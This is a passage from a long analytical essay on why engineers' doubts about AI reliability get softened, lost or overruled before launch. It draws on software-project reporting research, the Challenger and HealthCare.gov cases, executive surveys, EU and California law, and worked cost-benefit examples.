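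The remedy depends on why the warning weakens. If people are summarising honestly, attaching the tester's list helps. If the director has a stake in the launch, the committee needs to hear from someone who doesn't, or to see evidence it can check. If staff repeat the boss's opinion, the boss can ask for theirs before giving one.

### Evidence from software projects

Researchers have not followed warnings about AI reliability up through a firm, but since the late 1990s they have studied how people report the status of ordinary software projects. The settings are similar because a software project manager also describes technical work to an executive who can't easily inspect it and may cancel it.

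Much of the early work consisted of experiments in which people read about an imaginary project in trouble and said whether they would report it. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much harm would follow if the person kept quiet and the project failed, and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. Their model explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. They again found, at least for reporting inside the firm, that people who thought someone ought to report the bad news felt more responsible for doing so. But wrongdoing no longer made a significant difference to that feeling, and people who felt more responsible were now more reluctant, not less, to tell somebody in their own chain of command. So the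 original experiment gives only weak support to any particular cause of reluctance. If the new result about the chain of command is right, it is a problem for a bank that has no other route to the committee.

Other researchers studied the reports people do send. In *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, Snow and Keil (2002) distinguished error, a manager's honest misjudgement of the project's status, from bias, a deliberate slant in the report. In their model, error and bias together could make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the difference depended heavily on bias. Training managers to judge projects more accurately would therefore fix only part of the problem.

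The most commonly quoted figure comes from *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007), which estimates that managers slant 60 per cent of status reports on high-risk projects and are twice as likely to make things look better as worse. That means 40 per cent of reports are too optimistic, 20 per cent are too pessimistic and 40 per cent are not slanted. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for executives in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the study as a review of the records of 56 experienced project managers. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), an academic paper, describes it more carefully as a simulation based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers. The 60 per cent is an informed estimate, since nobody checked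 real reports against the truth.

Even a moderate slant distorts a report a lot if several people apply it in turn. The table shows the chance that the report is green after one, two and three people have written it up, given the 40-20-40 split and assuming that each person slants the previous person's report in the same way, by one colour at most.

| True status of the project | After one report | After two | After three |
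|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 80% | 72% | 67% |
| Amber | 40% | 48% | 51% |
| Red | 0% | 16% | 29% |

After one report, a project marked green cannot truly be red. After three, a truly red project is marked green nearly a third of the time, and a green mark is only a little over twice as likely to come from a sound project as from a failing one. Real reporting chains may do better, because a division head with thirty projects has less at stake in any one of them than its manager does. They may do worse if everyone knows that the person above wants to see green.

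Surveys suggest when people slant reports most. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers in 2009 about their reporting to executives. Rosier reports were associated with poorer reporting quality, and better reporting quality with better project performance. How much managers slanted their reports varied with the executive's power over them, their trust in the executive and how well the executive communicated with them. In Anandasivam and Premm's *Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals on government systems, people slanted reports more on projects that were large, important or had few controls. A bank's first customer-facing AI agent is likely to be important, and its controls are likely to be new. Both surveys relied on people describing their own behaviour at one point in time, so they can't show that a powerful executive causes slanted reports.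 For example, powerful executives may also get the more troubled projects.

The article for executives gives one reason a slant can feel harmless to the person applying it. Employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought they were responsible for it and still had time to fix it. The bank's team is in this position for most of the project, since the tester has reworded a prompt and the next test run might show no problems.

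### How people soften a report without lying

The most detailed evidence comes from Keil and colleagues, who did 118 interviews with 95 people connected with nine computer projects in one US state. All nine projects answered to an independent board that could cut off their funding. When the researchers chose the projects, the board rated eight of them green and one yellow. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine, so at least seven of the projects rated green had sent the board misleading information.

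Few of the tactics were plain lies. One supervisor knew that a training programme couldn't finish by the deadline. Anyone who did the sums could see this from the schedule in the monthly report, but the supervisor hadn't marked it as a risk. "It's there in black and white," he told the researchers. On another project, managers kept releases on time by cutting functions from each one, and did not mention the cuts. A third project was declared complete, and its unfinished work was moved into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", each too small for the board to oversee.

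All of these have equivalents in AI work. A team can report the wrong payment on page 40 of an appendix. It can also remove disputes involving two similar charges from the test set, on the grounds that a later version will handle them, which raises the pass rate.

The board's scrutiny seems to have made things worse. Project staff thought its questions were unfair and useless, so they volunteered less. The auditors took the thin answers for incompetence or deceit and asked more questions, which made staff even more guarded. One manager, asked for a schedule, answered "no" because the rollout plan had no dates yet. The researchers saw this whole cycle in five projects and parts of it in others. On the only project without misreporting, staff had met with the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain.

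Nine projects in one state can't show how common any of this is, and the board the researchers studied had sponsored their work. The reports were also mostly about budgets, deadlines and finished functions. An engineer can say with some confidence that half the functions are missing, but must partly guess how often an AI agent will fail, which gives everyone in the chain more room to choose a favorable interpretation.

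### Warnings that change their meaning

A warning can also change before it reaches the right people. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes how this happens to ethical concerns that software developers raise. Firms save effort by trusting developers about code, lawyers about law and product managers about customers. A concern that combines two subjects falls outside every role, and colleagues tend to give it less weight than either half deserves.

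Gogoll gives the example of a data engineer at an insurance company who notices that a pricing system uses customers' addresses to infer facts about their neighbourhoods, and so prices partly by race and income. If the engineer says so, a colleague may ask for a statistical test, which turns an objection to the design into a measurement task. Someone else may send the question to the legal department, which doesn't understand how the system works and advises everyone to "proceed with caution". Or the team may say that it only builds the model and another department decides how to use it. A colleague can also treat the concern as none of the engineer's business, and engineers who expect such answers stop raising concerns.

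A report of a plain defect will probably weaken less on the way up than an engineer's opinion that the launch should wait. That opinion combines a technical fact with a judgement about customers and risk, and a manager may send the judgement to compliance without the fact behind it.

Gogoll also gives a numerical illustration in which a decision raises ten ethical issues, but the relevant facts are so scattered that only six are visible to anyone. People recognise three of the six, and one of the three carries enough weight to influence the decision. Gogoll concludes that no single reform can close the gap. That is true in the illustration, but some reforms help more than others. If every recognised concern got a proper hearing, three issues would influence the decision. If people recognised all six visible issues but their concerns were heard no better than before, two would. The numbers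 are invented and the paper is theoretical, so this shows only that better listening could help more than better training.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) provide some of the missing evidence in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their job was to raise concerns, and product teams were mostly friendly to them, but they had no authority to require a change or delay a launch. The outcome of a concern therefore depended on personal relationships and persuasion.

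Some interviewees softened their warnings so that people would listen. One, called Kate in the study, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Engineers given tools for checking fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85, but there was often no clear answer. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that ignoring a harm would lose the firm more money than slowing the product down, and never saw anyone produce it. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the work depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

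A director at another large company, who didn't work on ethics, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer or accurately describing what reached him.

The study has limits as evidence about banks and benefits offices. Its subjects worked mainly at technology and consulting firms. The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, so people with grievances may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to. An engineer with a reliability doubt can also usually point to a failed test, an advantage the ethics workers lacked. But both groups lack authority, so the bank's tester can persuade a manager to pass on a warning in full but can't require it.

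### Which warnings should pass unfiltered

Managers who filter warnings can reasonably argue that somebody must. Suppose the bank has 30 AI projects, each with 200 known faults. A committee that gave every fault one minute would need 100 hours. Williamson made the same point about executives in general, that someone who is already fully occupied can take in more subjects only by learning less about each. Gogoll adds that much of what developers know is hard to put into words, and that there is too much of it for any reporting system to capture.

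If filtering is unavoidable, the bank can still decide that nobody in the chain may summarise certain items. A fault that moves a customer's money, or does something the bank can't undo, is an obvious candidate even if it has happened only once. So is an engineer's written opinion that the launch should wait. If one fault in a hundred qualified, the committee could read all of those reports in an hour, in the tester's own words and with the failing conversation attached. The other faults could still be summarised as a pass rate.

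People will be tempted to get round such a rule. The state's oversight board reviewed projects costing more than $500,000, and officials told Keil and colleagues that some agencies split their projects to stay under the limit. A programme director with a launch date could decide that a wrongly disputed payment doesn't count as moving a customer's money, since the bank can reverse it. The person who found the fault is therefore better placed than the director to judge whether it qualifies. Engineers could also misuse that power by calling every fault serious once they learn that only serious ones reach the committee.

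Engineers also can't always tell which faults are serious, because that may depend on law or customers they know little about. A tester would need to know banking law to follow the instruction "Report anything that could breach a regulation", but could follow "Report any test in which the agent acted on a payment the customer didn't mean" using only what they had already seen.

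## Third view: leaders are told and go ahead

Suppose the bank bans summaries of any fault that moves a customer's money. The launch committee reads the tester's own account of the wrong payment, with the failing conversation attached, asks two questions and approves the launch on the planned date. People who hold the third view think most doubts end this way, because leaders usually know enough to wait but have stronger reasons to go ahead.

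### The Challenger teleconference

The night before Challenger's launch is the standard example because the engineers were very direct. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. The rubber rings in the booster joints had been at 53 degrees on the coldest earlier launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from most of the people involved, so the evening is unusually well documented.

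At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's staff in Utah began a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that a cold ring would be like a brick pushed into a crack, while a warm one was like a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said the recommendation appalled him but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying.

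Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the Utah group muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour of launching at any point. When the line reopened, Kilminster recommended launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

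Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. That night he felt he had to show that they would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Feynman said at the hearing that a proof that every joint would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. The bank's tester could end up in Lund's position. With one failure in two relevant conversations, the tester can't prove that the agent will dispute the wrong payments for real customers, and nobody else can prove that it won't, so the committee's decision depends on which proof it requires.

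The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to "accommodate a major customer". But four senior officials, including the launch director and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, which fits this view badly. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to warn him that rough weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the rings, because he thought it was a matter for his own level and that the earlier call had resolved it.

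Challenger supports this view because the managers on the call heard the warning and went ahead. But the officials above them never received it, so the case also supports the view that warnings get lost on the way up.

### How a known fault came to count as normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that NASA's managers were not "amoral calculators", her term for people who act as the managers on the call do in the usual account, where they understand the danger and risk seven lives to protect the schedule. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report first led her to see the case as typical misconduct, and that she changed her mind only after reading the original documents in the National Archives.

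Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to the launch. When a booster came back with damage that nobody had predicted, engineers first treated it as an increased risk. They then looked for the cause, usually found something peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to show that the joint could tolerate the damage. Later flights often came back undamaged. When damage appeared again, they judged it against the limits they had already widened. Engineers and managers did this together, and each decision to keep flying looked sensible. Some damage also seemed natural on a vehicle designed for repeated flights. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

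She thinks pressure to keep to the schedule played a part, but that it worked earlier and less consciously than a bribe or a threat would. It made a long pause for more tests seem out of the question, so nobody weighed the pause against the danger. She also disagrees with the commission about Mulloy. She concluded that NASA's rules did not require him to tell his superiors about the argument, and that nobody broke a rule that night.

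Her account helps explain why such a direct warning had so little effect. NASA's engineers and managers trusted numbers, and Boisjoly could not put one on his concern when asked. The flight data could have supplied one. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against damage for all the flights, and the connection was plain, but nobody had drawn that chart in the rush to prepare for the call. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings but not a catastrophe, and the one who did fear a catastrophe had not said so during the call.

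The explanation has limits. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the NASA managers during the muted half-hour that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. He plainly didn't regard the launch as routine, and they heard him. Vaughan also studied one organisation in great depth, and a single case can't show how often leaders knowingly weigh a risk rather than gradually come to accept it. She does cite a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

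The same drift could easily happen in an AI project, because teams usually repair a language model's faults one at a time. The bank's agent disputes the wrong payment in March, refunds the wrong fee in April, and closes the wrong one of two savings accounts in May. Each time, the tester fixes the fault by rewording the prompt. By June the committee has a list of three resolved faults, which looks like progress, but nobody has asked why the agent keeps confusing similar items.

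### Eighteen warnings about HealthCare.gov

The best count of warnings that leaders received before a launch comes from a 2016 case study of HealthCare.gov by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services. The website, where people in 36 states could buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on 1 October 2013. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day. The investigators interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors, read thousands of documents, and counted 18 written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. All of them described the project's shortcomings in detail and were formally submitted to senior leaders or project managers at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency responsible for the site.

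In April 2013, TurningPoint, a firm that CMS had hired to assess progress, warned that inadequate planning for capacity was one of the ten greatest risks. Five days before the launch, officials discovered that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned and asked a contractor to double the computing capacity in 72 hours.

Leaders did respond, but weakly. After several people had advised CMS to put one person in charge, it gave the job to its chief operating officer, who already had a large one, and never formally announced the appointment. It cut features, including the Spanish-language site. Nobody in the leadership seriously discussed moving the date, and the investigators found several reasons:

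- Some staff and contractors believed the law fixed the October date. It actually required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January 2014.
- Some officials feared that a late launch would help opponents in Congress to repeal the whole Act.
- CGI Federal, the main contractor, never asked for more time, because the White House had publicly promised the date and the company expected a refusal.
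- Bad news had become so common that it no longer alarmed anyone, and officials were used to untidy launches. One described the launch itself as a test, after which CMS would fix whatever broke.

Only the second and third reasons involve people who understood the problem and judged that delay would be worse or impossible. The first is a factual mistake that a lawyer could have corrected in one sentence. The last is close to what Vaughan describes at NASA.

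The 18 warnings also don't prove that any one leader knew what all of them contained. TurningPoint's reports went only to technical staff, and the recommendations of another consultancy, McKinsey, went only to senior officials. During the last summer, technical staff avoided passing on more bad news, partly because they thought they would succeed in the end and partly because they had no time to answer questions. One official recalled senior colleagues in meetings who did "not know there is an enormous fire burning behind them". From February 2012, CGI Federal told CMS staff in many weekly status reports that late decisions were holding up the work. Its managers later regretted keeping to the normal chain of command instead of going straight to the head of CMS.

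One decision does fit the view exactly, because a named official heard a specific doubt and accepted the risk in writing. On 24 September the agency's chief information security officer objected that the main system had not had enough security testing. Three days later the head of CMS personally signed a six-month authorisation to operate it, on condition that the testing continued.

The plan to launch HealthCare.gov and repair it afterwards did work eventually. Within two months a reorganised team had the site working for heavy use, and 5.4 million people had chosen a health plan by the end of the first enrolment period. But the site's faults were obvious, because users couldn't log in and the news reported it. When an AI agent disputes the wrong payment, it still sends the customer a confirmation, and the bank may not hear about the error for weeks, if at all. A leader who has repaired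 several websites after launch could therefore be too confident about doing the same with an AI agent.

### What leaders stand to lose

If leaders go ahead because a delay would harm them personally, they should report that pressure in surveys. In 2026 the Harris Poll questioned 900 chief executives for Dataiku, a company that sells software for building and managing AI. The survey ran online from 2 February to 2 March in eight countries, at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI is Now the Defining Test of UAE CEO Tenure*. Dataiku's *The AI execution gap* reports that 80 per cent said their own position would be at risk if their company did not show measurable business gains from AI by the end of the year. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026) adds that 72 per cent of the American chief executives said their boards were pressing them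 for such results, up from 61 per cent in 2025.

The question asked about failing to show gains, so the answers are evidence of pressure to produce something, not of pressure to ignore faults. Other answers point towards caution. Seventy-seven per cent thought it likely that some chief executive would lose their job in 2026 because of a failed AI strategy or an AI-driven crisis, and a bad launch could cause such a crisis. Fifty-one per cent said they had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation. All of these figures should also be treated with care because Dataiku profits if executives worry about controlling their AI.

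Technology leaders, who usually stand between the engineers and the chief executive, describe a more direct pressure. TechBullion's *Are Tech Leaders Exaggerating the Progress of AI?* reports a survey by the software developer BairesDev in which about 79 per cent of American technology leaders felt pressed to overstate progress on AI. Nearly 47 per cent said that most of the pressure came from the board or the most senior executives. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the dates, and BairesDev sells development services to companies whose AI projects are struggling. Leaders who feel this pressure may not give in to it, but where they do, the board hears an overly optimistic account and has not really been told of the doubts.

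It may also be unclear whose decision it is. Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 executives and board members in February and March 2026. Gerut (2026) reports in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* that 90 per cent of the board members said the top executives and their direct reports were responsible for leading on AI. The top executives disagreed among themselves about who was accountable. Thirty-two per cent said the top team as a group, 27 per cent said the heads of individual businesses, 22 per cent said the level below the top team, and 17 per cent said the heads of functions such as finance or legal.

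*Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a second Pearl Meyer survey, of 116 people in May and June. Only 34 per cent of top executives said it was consistently clear who made the decisions about AI, compared with 53 per cent of board members and 57 per cent of managers below the top level. Each group probably contained only a few dozen people, so the differences are imprecise. They still suggest that a warning can reach a senior person who believes somebody else will deal with it, as seems to have happened repeatedly at CMS.

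Personal stakes can outweigh good information. Suppose postponing the agent would cost the bank $2 million and let the team fix it, and a serious failure after launch would cost $40 million. The bank should postpone if the chance of such a failure is above 5 per cent. Now suppose the programme director has a 30 per cent chance of losing the job if the launch is late, and a 60 per cent chance if it goes ahead and fails. A director who cares only about keeping the job will launch unless the chance of failure is above 50 per cent. The table shows how that limit moves when the stakes change. All the numbers are invented.

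| Chance of losing the job after a late launch | Chance of losing the job after a serious failure | The director launches unless the risk of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |

In the first row, a director who knows that the risk is 20 per cent will still launch, so even the tester's best report will make no difference. Making dismissal certain after a failure helps, but the director will still be willing to take six times the risk that makes sense for the bank. Not punishing delay helps far more. Few directors think only about their jobs, but a firm that wants a director to act on bad news should look at how it treated the last person who missed a deadline.

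### What the law asks of adopting firms

People who think leaders knowingly go ahead usually want someone outside the firm to be able to find out and impose a penalty. The European Union's AI Act does some of this. Article 26 sets out duties for "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, when the Act classes the system as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits.

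The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to do it, monitor how the system works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Of the Act's requirements, this last duty comes closest to what a worried engineer wants, because it gives the firm a legal reason to act on a well-founded doubt. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

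Most of this is not yet in effect. The duties for the uses just listed were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The bank's customer-service agent is probably not on the high-risk list, although an agent that assessed loan applicants would be.

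EU law on whistleblowers protects more people. A 2019 directive forbids retaliation against workers, including contractors and job applicants, who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. Firms with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to the authorities. If someone is harmed at work after reporting a breach, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

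An engineer in an adopting firm is therefore protected, but only when reporting a breach or something very likely to become one. The high-risk duties don't apply to deployers until December 2027, so until then an engineer can report little under the AI Act except breaches of its existing bans and some transparency rules. The directive also covers EU rules on financial services, consumer protection and personal data, which may be more useful to the bank's tester. It doesn't cover an opinion that the agent isn't ready.

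California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not protect the bank's engineers. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Even at those companies, its whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly concerns catastrophic dangers, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer at a Californian bank would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older state law that protects employees of any company who report, to the government or a superior, what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. As in Europe, reports about an unreliable system that breaks no law are not protected.

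Vaughan doubts that punishment alone would change much under any statute. A manager who sincerely believes a risk is acceptable doesn't expect a penalty, so the threat of one doesn't deter them. A fine can even add to the financial pressure that caused the trouble. She prefers frequent visits from regulators, because outsiders may notice what insiders have stopped noticing. She also favors rules that make top managers match their goals to their resources. Such a rule would have suited CMS, which had 51 of its own technical staff on HealthCare.gov until two months before the launch.

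### When a written doubt becomes evidence

The main objection to outside accountability is that it can discourage firms from writing doubts down. If a penalty depends on what a firm knew, the firm has a reason to know less or to leave less proof. Vaughan describes an internal memo that surfaced during an investigation of the Ford Motor Company. Officials had compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, which had a dangerous flaw, with the cost of the expected accidents, valuing each life lost at $200,000. A company could learn from this to value lives differently, or to hold such discussions by telephone, which leaves no written record.

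The AI Act could have a similar effect. A deployer must suspend a high-risk system once it has reason to think the system dangerous, and an engineer's email could supply that reason. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask the team to raise concerns only in meetings, or to record a fault as a "known limitation". Labels can matter even when no lawyer is involved. Aldrich testified that NASA's booster project had not classified erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so it sent him no anomaly reports about it.

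No one knows how often firms react this way to AI rules. Vaughan cites a review of several studies in which a threatening approach by regulators reduced compliance. She also expected frequent inspections to lead some employees to hide things more carefully, and to remind others of the proper standard.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring firms to keep records, even embarrassing ones. A deployer of a high-risk system will have to keep its logs, and the whistleblower directive obliges firms to record every report they receive. But a log contains only what the agent did. It would show that the agent disputed a payment, but perhaps not that it was the wrong payment. The tester's opinion that the launch should wait would be on record only if the tester wrote it down, and a firm worried about lawsuits could easily discourage that.

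## Fourth view: leaders are often right to discount the doubts

A launch committee may be right to approve the launch even after reading the tester's account of the wrong payment. People who hold the fourth view think this is common. Most of them accept what engineers report about the faults, but they point to the other things a decision-maker has to weigh.

The decision to deploy the agent depends partly on how well the bank manages without it. Suppose its call-centre staff, handling the same requests, dispute the wrong payment about 150 times a month. An agent that did so 100 times would be an improvement, and each month of delay would mean 50 more mistakes. The tester's job is to find errors, so the tester compares the agent with one that never makes any, but the committee ought to compare it with the staff.

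Delay also keeps the team from starting its next project and may let a competitor sign up customers first, and neither effect appears in a test log. In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), a survey of 800 American executives and 800 employees, 42 per cent of the executives named competitive pressure as a main reason for adopting generative AI. An executive responsible for 30 AI projects can also accept that one or two will go badly if the others earn enough to cover the losses, while the tester has only one project to think about.

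Holders of this view add that people close to failures give them too much weight. A tester who spent an afternoon tracing a wrong dispute will remember it better than the hundreds of conversations that went well. *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), published by Sinch, a company that sells messaging services to businesses, quotes a similar argument from Stefan Wenzel, chief product officer of SAP Engagement Cloud. He says that executives work with a longer horizon and can "see past the near-term friction", and that "the AI we have today is the worst AI we will ever have". But Sinch found that confidence rose with seniority and treats this as a warning sign.

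### When a doubt should stop a launch

This argument rests mostly on the rule behind the 5 per cent limit in the programme director's case. The firm should hold the launch when the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the cost of that fault, is greater than the cost of the delay. The threshold is therefore the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the fault.

Suppose a delay would cost the bank $0.5 million. If the agent only drafts disputes for staff, who check them before filing, a serious fault might cost $5 million in wasted work and repairs. The bank should delay the launch if the chance of such a fault is above 10 per cent. If the agent files disputes for customers by itself, a serious fault might cost $50 million in refunds, penalties and lost business, and the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

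The calculation assumes the delay would remove the fault. The table shows the threshold when the delay has only a 50% chance of removing it, and when a competitor's launch makes waiting more expensive. All the numbers are invented.

| Delay | Threshold if failure costs $5 million | Threshold if failure costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $0.5 million and removes the fault | 10% | 1% |
| Costs $0.5 million and has an even chance of removing the fault | 20% | 2% |
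| Costs $2 million and removes the fault | 40% | 4% |

Careful engineers worry about many systems that turn out to be sound. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, and that engineers raise doubts about 14 of those and about 294 of the 980 sound ones. The committee hears 308 doubts, of which 14 are correct, so a system that engineers doubt has a 4.5 per cent chance of a serious fault.

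If all the systems are tools for staff, holding all 308 launches would cost $154 million and going ahead would cost $70 million in failures, so the committee should overrule every doubt. If all of them deal directly with customers, going ahead would cost $700 million, so the committee should act on every doubt. An engineer could therefore raise the same concern, with the same evidence, about a staff tool and a customer-facing system, and the bank could be right to launch the first and hold the second. Unless somebody explains the calculation, the engineer will probably conclude that the committee doesn't listen.

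The example also suggests being careful with evidence from investigations. If the bank overrules all the doubts about its staff tools, 20 of them will fail, and an investigator will find that engineers had warned about 14, which looks damning. But the investigator has no reason to examine the 294 tools that engineers doubted and that worked. The Challenger and HealthCare.gov inquiries also followed failures, so they can't show how often leaders are right to overrule doubts. This does not excuse launching Challenger, because with seven lives at stake even a small chance of failure justified a delay.

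By the same test, a lack of reported doubts may not be enough to justify deployment. In the earlier example, the risk when no one raised doubts was 8 per cent in a talkative firm and 16 per cent in a quiet one. That would be low enough to deploy a staff tool only in the talkative firm, and too high to deploy a customer-facing agent in either.

Of the three numbers in the rule, engineers know most about the chance of a fault, while the finance and customer teams know more about what a failure or a delay would cost. An executive who overrules an engineer because delay is expensive can say so without disputing the engineer's estimate, but one who lowers the estimate needs evidence for the lower number. NASA's managers had no such evidence for their figure of 1 in 100,000.

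It also matters whose losses the firm counts. A wrongly decided dispute might leave a customer with an overdraft fee and a week of telephone calls, but cost the bank almost nothing. If the bank counts only its own losses, the rule will lead it to approve launches that do more harm than good.

The portfolio argument also has a weakness. Losses on a few projects average out only if the projects fail for different reasons. Thirty agents built on the same rented model could all confuse similar items, which would cause losses on many projects at once.

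### Objections that protect jobs

Leaders may also discount a doubt because of who raises it. A clerk whose work the agent would take over has a reason to find it unreliable. On this subject, executives are most likely to have seen WRITER's 2026 survey, in which 29 per cent of employees, and 44 per cent of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Seventy-six per cent of the executives surveyed called this a serious threat to their company's future.

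The word "sabotage" covers a wide range of behavior here. WRITER's examples are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training and ignoring company guidelines. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that some employees also admitted to deliberately producing poor work or tampering with performance measures to make AI look worse. Only these last two are sabotage in the ordinary sense. Someone who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot is breaking a security rule, but probably because they want to use more AI.

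In the 2025 edition of Writer's survey, 31 per cent of employees admitted to sabotage. The breakdown shows that 27 per cent had entered company information into an unapproved tool and 20 per cent were using tools their employer did not permit. It put tampering with performance measures, deliberately poor output and refusal to use AI or take training at one in ten. The list of ways workers were "retaliating" also includes the 16 per cent who knew of an AI security leak and did not report it. Holders of the first view would call that silence, and would want to know why those employees had not felt able to report the leak.

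The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. WRITER gives entering proprietary information into public AI tools as an example of sabotage, but it also reports that 35 per cent of employees had done this, while 29 per cent admitted to sabotage. Some employees must have done it without being counted as saboteurs, so the 29 per cent depends partly on how the survey asked the question.

Fear of losing their job was narrowly the most common motive. Angelo reports that, among employees who admitted to sabotage, 30 per cent said they feared AI would take their job, 28 per cent were concerned about its security, 26 per cent thought it diminished their value or creativity, and 26 per cent blamed a badly executed company strategy. ITPro adds that 20 per cent said the tools increased their workload. The shares total more than 100 per cent, so people could evidently give several reasons. Of all the employees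 surveyed, about 9 per cent admitted to sabotage and cited fear for their job, and about 8 per cent admitted to it and cited security. A leader who dismisses resistance as job protection would also be dismissing security concerns that the firm ought to investigate.

Charles Radclyffe, who founded a company that sells AI software, told ITPro that much of this so-called sabotage is a rational response to the way firms introduce AI. He thinks resistance usually means the technology isn't suitable or the incentives are wrong.

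A survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, a subsidiary of SAP, has a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reports that 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Fortune attributes this to fear of what happens when AI "works too well". But some of them may have sensibly chosen to work by hand because they found that the tool did a particular task badly.

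We can infer little from this about the bank's tester, because WRITER did not survey engineers. The little evidence about engineers suggests that they generally like AI. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis by Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. Directors and more senior leaders wrote about AI most positively, but software engineers were also more positive than negative. An engineer can still fear losing their job, but a leader has no good reason to assume that this fear is behind a particular warning.

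### How well practitioners judge AI

The best-known experiment on the subject found that people who work closely with AI expect too much of it, whereas they should expect too little if they give its failures too much weight.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

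The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

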